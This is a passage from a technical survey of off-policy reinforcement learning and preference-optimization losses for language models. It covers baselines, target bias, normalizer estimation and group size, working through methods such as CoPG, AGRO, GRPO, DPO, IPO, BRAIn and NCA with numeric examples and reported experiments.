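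They also compared the online methods on news summarization with a 770-million-parameter model, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 61% of the time, and to those of a regularized policy gradient 79% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fixed the policy-gradient model early, based on its performance after 10,000 steps, and then chose every other method's settings and checkpoint by its win rate against that model. The comparison between IPO and DPO is fairer because both were selected this way, although a win rate is also what online IPO optimizes. Tang and colleagues ran the offline versions on summarization and found that the losses performed roughly equally and that the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

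## Choosing a baseline when the responses come from another model

The choice of baseline affects only the variance of the gradient estimate when a model trains on its own fresh responses, but it can also change the policy that training converges to when the responses come from elsewhere, as in many preference datasets.

The score averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but generally not over samples from another distribution $\mu$. If each response has its own logit, the average score is

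$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mu - \pi,$$

a vector that points from the policy toward the data. Subtracting a baseline $b$ therefore adds $-b\,(\mu-\pi)$ to the average step. If the baseline is too low, training pulls the policy toward the data, and if it is too high, training pushes the policy away from them.

### What a wrong baseline does to the target policy

Suppose the three-response example has reached its target policy, (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), and the data contain A, B and C with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), so that the worst response is also the most common. Every regularized reward equals the soft value, 2.125, so the average step is

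$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(\tilde R(y)-b)\nabla\log\pi^*(y)\big] = (2.125-b)\,(\mu-\pi^*), \qquad \mu-\pi^* = (-0.605,\,-0.059,\,0.665).$$

The table shows this step for three baselines, and where training ends up if it starts from the uniform reference.

| Baseline | Value at the target | Step on A | Step on B | Step on C | Policy where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.287 | −0.126 | 1.413 | (0.216, 0.321, 0.464) |
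| Expected reward of the policy | 2.318 | 0.116 | 0.011 | −0.128 | (0.814, 0.165, 0.021) |
| Mean regularized reward of the data | 2.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) |

Without a baseline, training raises the probability of C because C is common in the data and has a positive reward. The final policy has an objective value $J$ of 1.62, down from 1.833 for the reference policy it started from. If the data had been mostly good responses, the same error would have looked like progress, because the update is then close to imitation. The error also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward. Subtracting 10 from every reward leaves the target policy unchanged but reverses the error, pushing the policy away from the data.

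The second row uses the standard baseline in reinforcement learning, the policy's expected reward, recomputed as the policy changes. The error is 11 times smaller and has the opposite sign, so training overshoots away from C. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the soft value equals the target policy's expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. The error remains because the expected reward leaves out this KL penalty, which is 0.192 here and matches, up to rounding, the gap between the expected reward of 2.318 and the soft value of 2.125.

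Averaging the regularized reward instead restores the penalty. At the target policy, this average equals the soft value regardless of which distribution the responses are sampled from.

### Pairing responses cancels the baseline

A step on two responses with a common baseline normally has the form $(\tilde R(y)-b)\nabla\log\pi(y) + (\tilde R(y')-b)\nabla\log\pi(y')$, and off-policy the result depends on $b$. If each response instead has the other's regularized reward as its baseline, the step becomes

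$$\big[(\tilde R(y)-b)-(\tilde R(y')-b)\big]\,g = (D-\Delta)\,g, \qquad g=\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y').$$

Any constant $b$ drops out, so nobody has to know the soft value. The partition function dropped out of DPO in the same way.

Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), the method that Flet-Berliac and colleagues propose, turns this step into a loss for pairs of scored responses. For each pair, training maximizes

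$$\ell(y,y') = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(D-\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)\Delta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big[D^2-(D-\Delta)^2\Big].$$

The factor ½ on $\Delta$ is needed because the weight $D-\Delta/2$ also depends on the policy, and differentiating it supplies the other half. The second expression comes from completing the square. Since $D$ does not depend on the policy, maximizing $\ell$ is equivalent to minimizing the squared loss on reward differences, $(D-\Delta)^2$.

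The main theorem assumes that the two responses come from distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with the same support as the reference policy. The target policy $\pi^*$ is then the unique maximizer of the average of $\ell$, regardless of how often $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ produce each response. At $\pi^*$ every squared error is zero, so no policy can do better. Any maximizer $\pi$ must also have $D=\Delta$ for every pair, so the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)$ is the same for all responses. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so this ratio is 1 and $\pi=\pi^*$.

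If we average the gradient over the data, the baseline reappears:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_1}\Big[\big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}[\tilde R]\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu_2}\Big[\big(\tilde R(y')-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[\tilde R]\big)\nabla\log\pi(y')\Big].$$

The baseline for a response from one source is the mean regularized reward of the other source's responses. The method uses no importance weights, so it works even when the data's sampling probabilities are unknown, as with text written by people.

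Two-sample RLOO has the same update as CoPG up to a constant factor. Its usual derivation requires samples from the current policy, but the theorem shows that the update has the right solution on other data too. The cancellation also occurs in IPO, the special case with a fixed reward gap, but the guarantee does not hold there because a fixed gap leaves out how much better one response is than the other.

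The running example comes from a bandit experiment in the same paper, in which Flet-Berliac and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs, taking one response from the distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the other from (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). They trained policies on these pairs with several methods and measured regret, the amount by which the trained policy's $J$ falls short of the maximum. CoPG reached zero regret. A policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse. Using the exact expected reward as the baseline improved the result, but the policy gradient settled on a biased solution, as did IPO.

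Flet-Berliac and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts, treating a learned reward model as the true reward. DPO and IPO trained on the same pairs, with the higher-scoring response marked as chosen. With the best $\beta$ for each method, CoPG reached the highest reward, followed by IPO and then DPO. They suggest that DPO does poorly because it trains on each pair with only one deterministic label, which fits the earlier analysis of one-sided labels. The comparison covers one task and no online method. Because the same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the results, the comparison shows how well each method optimizes a given reward, but not whether the summaries improved.

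### From pairs to groups

AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization), the algorithm that Tang and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper, reaches a similar result without starting from pairs. It starts from the constancy of the regularized reward at the target policy, which they call generation consistency. Any spread in the regularized reward is then a sign that the policy is not yet optimal, and the loss measures this spread directly:

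$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\tilde R(y)\big].$$

Its gradient descent step is

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde R]\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

The baseline here follows from the loss. With $n$ responses per prompt, AGRO estimates it by the leave-one-out mean, as RLOO does. If there is only one response per prompt, there are no others to average, so training has to fit a separate estimate of the soft value for each prompt alongside the policy.

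The variance of a random quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. The AGRO loss is half the variance of the regularized reward, and the regularized rewards of two responses differ by $D-\Delta$, so the loss is a quarter of the average of $(D-\Delta)^2$. AGRO and CoPG therefore minimize the same quantity, up to a constant, when both responses in a pair come from the same source.

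Both methods put the KL penalty inside the reward that multiplies each sampled score. Many policy gradient implementations instead use the raw reward there and add the gradient of the KL divergence as a separate term. The two versions agree on average on fresh samples but not off-policy. Tang and colleagues show this on a small problem with responses drawn from the reference policy, where the version with a separate KL term fails to converge to the optimum.

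The running example shows how large the error can be. With data frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and a mean-reward baseline, the reward term applies constant pushes of 0.115, 0.130 and −0.245 to the logits of A, B and C. The separate KL term can't fully offset the push on C, so C's probability falls to zero. A and B end up at about 0.485 and 0.515, with B ahead only because it is twice as common in the data.

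The evidence is weaker for language models. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the most extreme test, all responses came from the reference model and stayed fixed. AGRO reached a higher peak than a policy gradient with a separate KL penalty. Without any penalty, performance collapsed after several passes over the data. When training mixed fresh and replayed responses, AGRO and the policy gradient performed about equally well. The placement of the penalty therefore seems to matter mainly when the data are far from the policy, though Tang and colleagues caution that AGRO can also become unstable in that case.

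They also tested a version for on-policy training that accounts for how changes in the policy affect the variance. This adds a term to the gradient, so the update no longer follows $\nabla J$, although its optimum is still $\pi^*$. This version improved test performance by 7% over the reference model, compared with 4% for the ordinary policy gradient, so departing from the true gradient can help if the optimum stays the same.

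### Two ways to keep the solution in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which off-policy updates can have the right solution at all. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,(\tilde R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where the weight $\omega$ and the baseline $b$ may both depend on the policy. They call an update consistent if the optimal policy is a stationary point, which is the same as having no target bias. Their Proposition 1 states that a consistent update with a KL penalty must meet at least one of two conditions at $\pi^*$:

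- The weight is proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$, the importance weight of the whole response.
- The baseline equals the soft value.

For a single prompt with separate logits, the reason takes a few lines. At $\pi^*$, the regularized reward minus the baseline is the same number $c$ for every response. If $c=0$, the step is zero and the second condition holds. Otherwise the weighted average of the scores must itself be zero, which requires

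$$\mu(y)\,\omega(y) = \pi^*(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\omega(y') \quad\text{for every } y.$$

Dividing by $\mu(y)$ shows that $\omega$ is proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$. Cao and colleagues' proof applies the same reasoning to each token and multiplies the results. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and no single baseline can also match the rewards of the other responses, so only the importance weights remain.

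Importance weights also recover the true gradient at every policy, not only at the optimum, but the variance of a whole response's weight typically grows exponentially with length. For example, if the per-token ratios are independent with mean 1 and variance 0.01, the weight for a 1,000-token response has a variance of about 21,000. Cao and colleagues therefore don't use importance weights for language models.

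Proposition 1 gives a necessary condition that rules out many combinations of weights and baselines, but an update that meets it could still have other stationary points or fail to reach $\pi^*$. Using the grouped mean, which is the average regularized reward of the responses to the same prompt, as the baseline avoids both problems when each response has its own logit and there is full support. At $\pi^*$, the grouped mean equals the soft value, so every term of the update is zero. Away from $\pi^*$, the update descends the variance loss, which is a convex quadratic in the logits and has $\pi^*$ as its only solution.

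The grouped mean does not remove gradient bias. At the example's uniform start, the average step with this baseline on the data (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is (0.115, 0.130, −0.245), while the true gradient is (0.222, 0.056, −0.278). These directions differ by 21 degrees, and the update initially favors B over A. This preference disappears as B's regularized reward falls, but it persisted when the KL term was separate.

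The argument also requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this condition because each new token is appended to the text. The condition fails for an agent that queries a changing website, since the same action can lead to different outcomes. The regularized reward is then constant only on average over those outcomes, and $\pi^*$ is generally not a stationary point.

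### How much of the response space the data must cover

With finite data, the policy that minimizes the variance loss is only an estimate of $\pi^*$. Cao and colleagues bound its regret, with high probability and up to a constant, by

$$(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C)\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $H$ is both the length of a response and the maximum total reward, $B$ bounds the size of the implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\zeta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem assumes that $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates.

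The constant $C$ measures coverage as the largest chi-squared divergence, summed over tokens, between what any candidate policy would generate and what the data contain. This divergence is large if a policy often generates something rare in the data. For a policy that always answers A in the example, $1+C$ is 10 if A makes up a tenth of the data, but 1,000 if A makes up a thousandth. The bound requires 100 times as many prompts in the second case for the same guarantee.

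The data must cover every candidate policy, not just the target policy. Otherwise a poor policy could look optimal because the data contain few of the responses that would expose it. Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a small constant relaxes this requirement but also moves the solution slightly. Full coverage is a strong assumption because a fine-tuned language model can represent a very wide range of policies, and the bound on implicit rewards does not hold automatically either. The theorem is better read as an account of what can go wrong than as a guarantee for a particular training run.

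### Group-relative REINFORCE on old data

GRPO and related methods often apply their group-mean baseline to responses generated several updates earlier. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the update with this baseline without assuming anything about where the responses came from.

Their derivation sets a new objective at each step, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference for the KL penalty. The solution of this objective has equal regularized rewards for all responses, so they define a loss that sums the squared differences in regularized reward over all pairs in the group. They then take a single gradient step from $\pi_t$. Every implicit reward is zero there, because the policy and the reference coincide, and the step reduces to a positive multiple of

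$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R(y_i)-\bar R\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_i), \qquad \bar R=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}R(y_i).$$

This justifies each step as progress on a sensible local objective, but it doesn't show that a long series of steps leads to the best policy. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. They appear in the data with frequencies 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58 and the push on the logits is (−0.174, 0.132, 0.042). The push never changes, because the reference moves with the policy and the implicit rewards return to zero at every step. The second response gains fastest only because it is common, and its probability approaches 1.

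A KL penalty toward a fixed reference prevents this. With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, the grouped mean of the regularized reward leads to a policy with 88% of its probability on the third response. As the second response becomes more probable, its implicit reward grows until it offsets the advantage that response gets from being common.

GRPO has two other safeguards on old data. It gives each token an importance weight, and it uses clipping to block further updates to a token once its probability has moved too far. When Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, removing the importance weights gave results nearly identical to GRPO, but removing clipping as well made training collapse. Widening the clipping range from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without causing instability, except when all data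 came from the initial model.

These results fit Proposition 1, which requires a weight on the whole response to remove the target bias. A weight on each token could not have removed it. Clipping does not remove it either, but it limits how far the policy can move before new responses arrive, and these bring the data closer to the policy again.

### When the data decide which response wins

The uniqueness results for CoPG and AGRO assume that each response has a reward, so some policy can fit every pair at once. The frequencies in the data then affect the speed of training but not its solution. Preference labels may not be consistent with any single set of rewards, because judges may weigh different qualities in different comparisons.

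Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what IPO and DPO learn from such preferences when both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. IPO has a closed-form solution,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big),$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from the data. DPO has no closed form. As in the online case, its implicit rewards must reproduce each response's average win rate, here measured against the data, even if they get individual pairs wrong. A higher implicit reward always implies a higher average win rate, so DPO and IPO order the implicit rewards in the same way. Both rank a response by how often it beats the responses that happen to be in the dataset.

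Suppose judges compare three new responses, X, Y and Z. They prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time and Y to Z 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry cannot fit these numbers, since the first and third would imply that X beats Z 97% of the time. X wins both of its comparisons, so it is the natural choice for the top rank. The table gives the solutions for a uniform reference and $\beta=0.5$.

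| Data frequencies of X, Y, Z | IPO solution | DPO solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.36, 0.41, 0.23) | (0.34, 0.61, 0.05) |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.36, 0.23) | (0.57, 0.38, 0.05) |

With uniform data, both methods rank Y first because it beats the weak response Z so often. If Z appears less often, the direct comparison between X and Y gets more weight, and X ranks first. More labels at the same frequencies would make the estimates of these solutions more precise but would not change which response ranks first.

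Chen and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Whenever some response beats every other one head to head, there is a sampling distribution for which IPO ranks it first, but no single distribution does this for all preferences. They construct these distributions by placing more of the data on preferred responses, which a capable model would tend to generate. For DPO, they prove that the solution is independent of the sampling frequencies if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

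IPO's solution depends on the frequencies even under Bradley-Terry, but with a uniform reference, its ranking does not. In the running example, changing the data from uniform to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) moves the IPO policy only from (0.431, 0.346, 0.223) to (0.426, 0.351, 0.223). The ranking also stays the same under any preferences where, for every three responses, the judges prefer the best to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. The X, Y, Z example violates this condition because X beats Z less often than Y does.

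Sampling has a stronger effect when each trained policy generates the data for the next round. Chen and colleagues analyze rounds in which IPO reaches its exact solution before sampling starts again. With a fixed uniform reference and rock-paper-scissors preferences, where each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, the uniform policy is a stationary point. With fully on-policy data, it is unstable if $\beta<a/\sqrt3$, a threshold of about 0.17 when each response beats the next 80% of the time. Below this threshold, the policy keeps oscillating because when one response becomes common, the next round favors the response that beats it.

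Mixing in data from a fixed source or raising $\beta$ restores stability. Replacing the reference with the latest policy in every round always produces instability when preferences are cyclic, and drives the policy toward a single response when they are consistently ordered. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with preferences built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. They kept 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 ordered ones, so collapse onto one response was relevant to far more sets than oscillation was. The simulations iterated the formulas directly instead of training a language model, whose shared parameters and incomplete optimization could slow or alter either effect.

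## Choosing how many responses to compare per prompt

A loss whose baseline must equal the soft value depends on the partition function $Z$. Training can only estimate $Z$ from a few responses per prompt, and the resulting estimate of $\log Z$ is too low on average. Some losses cancel this error, so even two responses per prompt lead to the right policy. Others need a number of responses that grows quickly with the distance between the target and reference policies.

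### Why a small sample underestimates the normalizer

With a reference policy that sums to one, $Z$ is the average of $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. The natural estimate averages over $K$ samples:

$$\hat Z = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{R(y_i)/\beta}, \qquad y_i\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

This estimate is unbiased for $Z$, but the loss uses $\log Z$. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of $Z$ lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of $\log\hat Z$ is never above $\log Z$.

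In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, $\log Z$ is 4.25. With one sample, $\log\hat Z$ is $R(y)/\beta$, which averages 3.67. The gap of 0.58 equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

| Samples | Average error in $\log Z$ | Average error in the baseline $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

For larger samples, the error is close to $-0.35/K$. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) proves a bound that also falls as $1/K$, but its constant is about 90 times too large in this example.

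Their method, CBPO, shows how the error enters training. For each response, up to a constant factor, it minimizes

$$\big(\tilde R(y) - \beta\log\hat Z\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the regularized reward. The gradient descent step is $2\beta\,(\tilde R(y)-\beta\log\hat Z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so the estimate acts as a baseline. Because it is too low on average, it pulls the policy toward the data, which makes training more conservative when the data come from the reference policy.

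Using a response's own reward to estimate its baseline adds another bias, because a high reward raises $\hat Z$ and so reduces the weight on that response's gradient. Leaving the response out of the average, as RLOO does, removes this dependence but not the Jensen error.

CBPO computes $\hat Z$ once per prompt, from 24 reference responses, and freezes it. Each prompt therefore keeps its own error throughout training, and errors average out only across prompts. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are correct, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=0.1$. The true $\log Z$ is 7.7, but about 8% of such prompts will have no correct response among the 24, so their estimate of $\log Z$ will be 0. If a correct response to one of these prompts appears later, the loss is smallest when its probability is 22,000 times the reference value, even though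 the total probability of correct responses can rise only tenfold, from 10% to 100%.

CBPO still works in practice. On four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, CBPO trained only on current responses averaged 41.8% correct, compared with 41.4% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. When trained on offline data, CBPO averaged 38.3%, compared with 37.0% for DPO. The two methods in the offline comparison differ in both loss and data, so the results do not isolate the effect of the normalizer.

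### Normalizing the policy as well as the target

BRAIn, the method that Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, propose, makes errors in the normalizer cancel. It starts from the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, whose descent direction is the average score under the target policy:

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

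Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so BRAIn draws $n$ responses from another distribution $\mu$ and reweights them by self-normalized importance sampling:

$$u_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\,e^{R(y_i)/\beta}}{\mu(y_i)}.$$

The exact importance weight would also contain $1/Z$, but this factor is common to all the weights and cancels in the division.

Every weight in the step $\sum_i u_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is positive, so it needs a baseline, as REINFORCE does. BRAIn uses the policy's average score, which is zero, and estimates it from the same $n$ responses, again with self-normalized weights:

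$$v_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}.$$

Subtracting the two estimates gives the BRAIn step,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-v_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

A response gains probability when the target gives it a larger share of the group than the policy does. If the uniform reference draws A and C, the target weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the policy weights are ½ each. The step therefore multiplies A's score by +0.45 and C's by −0.45.

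Both self-normalized averages are biased, so the step does not follow the gradient of the forward KL exactly. Pandey and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless an unbiased estimate of the descent direction for another divergence, the average KL between the two sets of weights:

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\mu}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}\right].$$

The proof is short. Only $v_i$ depends on the policy, and differentiating its logarithm gives

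$$\nabla\log v_i = \nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\sum_j v_j\nabla\log\pi(y_j).$$

Multiplying by $u_i$ and summing gives the BRAIn step, because the $u_i$ add up to one.

The divergence $D_n$ is zero only if $u_i=v_i$ in every possible group, which requires the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)$ to be the same for any two responses that can occur together. With full support and at least two responses per group, this implies $\pi=\pi^*$. BRAIn therefore has gradient bias relative to the forward KL but no target bias for any group size of two or more.

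When the samples come from the policy, each $v_i$ is $1/n$ and the $u_i$ are a softmax of the regularized rewards divided by $\beta$. Near the target these rewards are almost equal, so $u_i-v_i$ is approximately $(\tilde R(y_i)-\bar R)/(n\beta)$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean regularized reward. This is the weight RLOO gives $y_i$, up to a constant factor.

### From a group to a DPO pair

If the samples come from the reference policy, the weights simplify to two softmaxes. The target weights use $R(y_i)/\beta$ and the policy weights use $\log\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$. Now take two responses and replace the target weights by a hard label, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The divergence between the weights becomes

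$$-\log v_w = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

the DPO loss with $\beta=1$. The hard label has erased the target's own $\beta$.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss from the problem of identifying which response in a group came from the target policy, when the others came from the reference. Given only the rewards, the probability that response $i$ came from the target is the softmax of $R(y_i)/\beta$. The paper's InfoNCA loss uses cross-entropy to train the policy to match these probabilities. It also multiplies the policy's log-ratios by an adjustable coefficient, so with two responses and a hard label it reduces to DPO for any $\beta$.

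InfoNCA does not use importance weights for responses from other models. Its solution does not require them because, at the target policy, the two softmaxes agree for every group of responses, regardless of their source.

Even with two responses, soft labels keep the implicit reward difference $\Delta$ finite, but hard labels that always favor the same response do not. With soft labels, the residual is $\sigma(D/\beta)-\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$, which is zero when $\Delta$ equals the true difference $D$.

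### What changes when the group grows

Group size still affects the path of training. If training starts at the reference policy and samples from it, the average BRAIn step on the logits is exactly $p_n-\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $p_n$ is the distribution of a response chosen by drawing $n$ responses from the reference policy and then picking response $i$ with probability $u_i$.

| Responses per group | Distribution $p_n$ over A, B, C | Average first step |
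|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.485, 0.367, 0.148) | (0.152, 0.033, −0.185) |
| 4 | (0.603, 0.332, 0.066) | (0.269, −0.001, −0.268) |
| Unlimited | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | (0.372, −0.074, −0.298) |

Comparing responses in pairs raises the probability of B at first, because B beats C by more than it loses to A. Comparing them in large groups lowers the probability of B, because its final value is below a third. Both methods lead to the same target policy if training runs to convergence.

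The same table shows where the policy settles without BRAIn's baseline. The step $\sum_i u_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is then, on average, maximum-likelihood training on samples from $p_n$, so with a fixed sampler the policy settles at $p_n$ instead of $\pi^*$. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that $\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is never larger than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For pairs in the example, the divergence is 0.10 for $p_n$ and 0.38 for $\pi^*$.

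An ordinary importance-weighted baseline averages exactly zero, so it reduces noise but leaves the mean step and its target bias unchanged. BRAIn's self-normalized baseline has a nonzero average when the policy differs from $\pi^*$. Its bias offsets the bias in the target weights, and the two cancel in every group when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Chen and colleagues also propose a loss, NCA, that fits each response's log-ratio separately instead of comparing responses, so $Z$ no longer cancels and must be estimated. If the responses come from the reference and the log-ratios are unscaled, its solution for groups of $K$ is again $p_K$. With pairs and hard labels, its solution is the distribution of the better of two reference responses. In the example, this is (0.56, 0.33, 0.11), whereas DPO has no finite solution.

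This bias can be useful. DPO constrains only relative probabilities, so the chosen response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more, while NCA anchors the absolute probabilities. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 24.5% before training on pairs of reasoning solutions, 25.5% after training with DPO, and 35.7% after training with NCA. The larger Mixtral model's average rose from 56.3% to 57.9% with NCA and fell to 50.1% with DPO.

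### The evidence for larger groups

Pandey and colleagues tested BRAIn in 2024 on Reddit summarization and on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They generated 32 responses per prompt and measured how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the dataset's answer. They used the reference policy as the initial sampler $\mu$ and replaced it with the latest policy after every 250 updates.

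On the dialogue data, they changed DPO into BRAIn one step at a time.

| Training method | Win rate, training reward model | Win rate, separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 16 pairs, hard labels | 87% | 67% |
| Soft labels | 89% | 69% |
| One group of 32 in place of 16 pairs | 93% | 74% |
| Refreshed sampler (BRAIn) | 95% | 74% |

Switching from pairs to a group gained about 4 points on each measure, more than any other change. Both versions used the same number of responses per prompt, so the gain did not come from generating more of them. However, a group of 32 contains 496 possible pairs, and the pairwise version used only 16. The extra comparisons or the different path toward the target could explain the gain, and the experiment does not separate the two.

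BRAIn's win rate improved as the group size increased to about 8 responses per prompt, then leveled off. DPO kept improving slowly up to 32.

The baseline mattered far more than the group size. BRAIn's win rate under the training reward model fell from 95% to 61% on summarization and 59% on dialogue when the baseline was not self-normalized, and to 61% and 58% with no baseline. Pandey and colleagues attribute the drop to variance, and their estimator was less noisy than the alternatives in a Gaussian test problem. The two ablated versions performed almost equally, which also fits the bias argument, since an unbiased baseline does not change the average step.

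These results have two limitations. The experiments averaged log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, so the weights were not true importance weights and the theorem does not strictly apply. The models were also small by current standards; the dialogue experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller benefit on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. They always kept the best response and added weaker ones. The score, averaged over their two losses and two chat benchmarks, rose from 81.9 with two responses to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. Training DPO on all six pairs worked no better than training it on one, which they take as support for the multi-response loss. But DPO also differs from that loss in using hard labels. In human comparisons, DPO trained on the best response paired with each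 of the other three beat ordinary DPO 58% of the time, about as often as InfoNCA did (57%).

### The mean reward as a substitute for the normalizer

Later work on reasoning models went in the opposite direction and used a cruder substitute for the normalizer. Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 fit the policy with a squared loss that replaces $\beta\log Z$ with the mean reward of the sampled responses. The reference policy in this loss is $\pi_t$, the policy that generated the current batch, so it changes with each new batch.

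The mean reward averages many one-sample estimates of the soft value. Because this averaging happens outside the logarithm, a larger group reduces the variance but leaves the one-sample bias of −0.58 in $\log Z$ unchanged.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, derive where this loss leads with unlimited data. Its solution maximizes

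$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average squared deviation of $\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)$ from 1 over samples from $\pi_t$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is not a setting. It takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example the solution is (0.620, 0.321, 0.059), which is closer to uniform than the target policy, (0.705, 0.260, 0.035).

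The effect is strongest on hard prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, if 10% of the current responses are correct, one exact update raises that share to almost 100% with the true normalizer and to 90% with the mean-reward version. If only 1% are correct, the true normalizer still gives almost 100%, but the mean-reward version gives 38%.

A smaller update is an advantage when the group is small, because the estimated normalizer can produce either no change or an enormous one depending on whether a single response happens to be correct. Suppose 1% of responses are correct and each prompt has 16 responses. In 85% of groups, no response is correct and both versions leave the policy unchanged. In most of the others, exactly one is correct. The estimated normalizer then sets the target probability of each wrong response to about one thirty-millionth of its current value, while the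 mean reward sets it to about a quarter.

Xu and colleagues put the threshold at about $1/p$ responses per prompt, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are correct. With fewer responses, the estimated normalizer has a much larger error bound than the alternative, but with more it can be more accurate.

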